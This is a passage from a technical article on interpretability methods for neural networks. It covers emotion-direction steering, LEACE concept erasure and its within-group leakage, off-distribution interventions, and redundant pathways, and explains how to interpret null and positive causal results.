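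The evidence so far is only correlational, and Barenholtz found that static word vectors can also classify emotions in stories of this kind. Sofroniew and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a steering experiment, in which they added an emotion direction to the activations for half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the "blissful" change and about 15% after the "hostile" one.

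They repeated this with 35 emotions. The more positively a direction had correlated with the scores earlier, the more steering with it tended to raise them (r = 0.85). They added every direction at the same relative strength, so general damage from a large change can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. This pattern is more convincing than one large effect would be.

The steering strength was half the average length of the activation vectors, applied across several middle layers. The experiment therefore shows that a large push along these directions can change the model's choices, but it doesn't measure how much the directions contribute without steering. It also doesn't show how steering changes the choices. Adding the "hostile" direction to the activations at the words that describe an activity might make the model process it as a different, nastier activity, which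 would lower the activity's score without any separate mechanism for emotions.

### When a decoder misses what is left

Even if a decoder performs at chance after an erasure, the activations may still contain information about the property. LEACE guarantees chance performance only for linear decoders on the data used to fit it. The property can also remain decodable within groups of inputs even when it isn't across all inputs.

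Suppose 80% of Anna's recordings are questions and 80% of Ben's are statements. One unit has the value *t*, which is +1 for questions and −1 for statements. Another has the value *s*, which is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben. LEACE sets the second unit to zero and changes the first to *t* − 0.6*s*. The first unit's average is now zero for both speakers, so a linear decoder can't identify the speaker. But among questions alone, its value is 0.4 for Anna and 1.6 for Ben, which separates them perfectly. The network's next nonlinear step could use this difference to recover the speaker.

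*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens with real data. The study tested LEACE on four image networks, using 85 pairs of attributes from a dataset of celebrity photographs. In all four networks, the erased attribute could still be decoded within groups that shared the other attribute. The results of overall and within-group tests differed more when the two attributes were more closely associated.

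They also studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE had erased information about the tube, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Across all patients, a decoder predicted its presence less well than the diagnosis alone would, so that result by itself would have made the erasure look successful.

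He and colleagues prove that this can't be fully avoided. If two binary properties are associated, no change to the activations can keep one linearly readable while hiding the other from linear decoders both overall and within groups. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each group. In the example with Anna and Ben, it would keep the difference between questions and statements and remove only the information about the speaker that goes beyond that difference. This makes it useful for testing whether the network uses the speaker apart from the type of sentence.

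In speech networks, a property erased from one frame can also survive in others. According to *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), a single frame encodes the previous and next phones as well as the current one, each along its own directions. The speaker stays the same throughout the recording, so erasing speaker identity from one frame achieves little if later layers can copy it from other frames. The researcher should change every frame and train new decoders on the later layers, where a trace that was hard to decode may have become easier to decode.

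### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can also combine values that never occur together. Suppose a layer has two units whose activations for real recordings always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Copying the first value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively swapping single units produces such points unless the activations fill a box aligned with the units. In tests on language models, three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, also produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

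Whether this matters depends on the rest of the network. If the next weights multiply the unusual part by zero, it has no effect. But suppose a unit in the next layer activates only when the two values add up to more than 1.5. Within the circle, their sum is at most about 1.41, so the unit is inactive for every real recording. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the unit activates and may change the output through a pathway that is not normally used. The output might even change in the predicted way, which would look like evidence that the network uses the property.

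Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps the changed activations close to natural ones. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the difference between changed and natural activations without making the swaps less accurate. They present the penalty as a first step, and it applies only to interventions that involve training. With simple steering, a researcher can limit the shift to the range that real recordings cover and check whether the effect grows steadily with the size of the shift or appears only at extreme values.

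### Backup routes

A network can also hold the same information in several places. Suppose two units are both 1 for Anna and 0 for Ben, and the next stage takes the larger of the two values. Setting just one unit to zero doesn't change the output, so only setting both to zero shows that the output depends on the speaker.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on completing sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and picked out 15 directions that responded strongly to particular names. Erasing one of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. With all 15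 erased, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

These 15 directions accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the names could easily have been encoded elsewhere. More selective directions tended to have smaller causal effects (r = −0.56). A researcher who tested only the directions that respond most clearly to a name would therefore have underestimated the effect of the others.

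Munigety also reworded the prompts and tried new names and topics. The directions often kept responding as before, but erasing them had a much weaker effect. By contrast, swapping the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, restored nearly all of the preference for the right name with both the original and the reworded prompts. The study covers only one small model and 16 names, but it shows why a causal effect found on one set of inputs needs to be tested on others, even when the direction still seems to detect the same thing.

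### What a null or positive result allows

Suppose a researcher erases information about the speaker from every frame at layer 9 of the transcription network. New decoders then fail to identify the speaker, even within groups, but the number of wrong words stays the same. The researcher can conclude that, for recordings like these, the transcript doesn't depend much on the erased differences at layer 9. The network may still have used information about the speaker in earlier layers, for example to adjust for vocal tract length, and carried it along afterwards. Elazar and colleagues offer the same explanation for phrase boundaries in BERT.

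A null result is more convincing if the same procedure has a clear effect where one is expected. The version of wav2vec 2.0 tuned to identify speakers is a good model for this check, since the speaker columns explained most of the variance in its upper layers. If erasing speaker information from those layers doesn't ruin the model's accuracy, the erasure is too weak to support any conclusion about transcription. The researcher should also report a confidence interval, because "fewer than 0.1 extra errors per 100 words" is a much stronger finding than "no significant difference".

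If the output changes more than it does after random changes of the same size, the erased directions matter to the network under the test conditions. But pitch or accent may lie along the same directions, so the effect may not be due to the speaker's identity. Swapping values between two women with similar pitch and the same accent would help to separate these explanations, as would checking that phones and tones are as easy to decode after the change as before. Swaps between real recordings also keep the size of each change along the speaker directions within the natural range, so they give a better idea than strong steering of how much the network ordinarily relies on the property.
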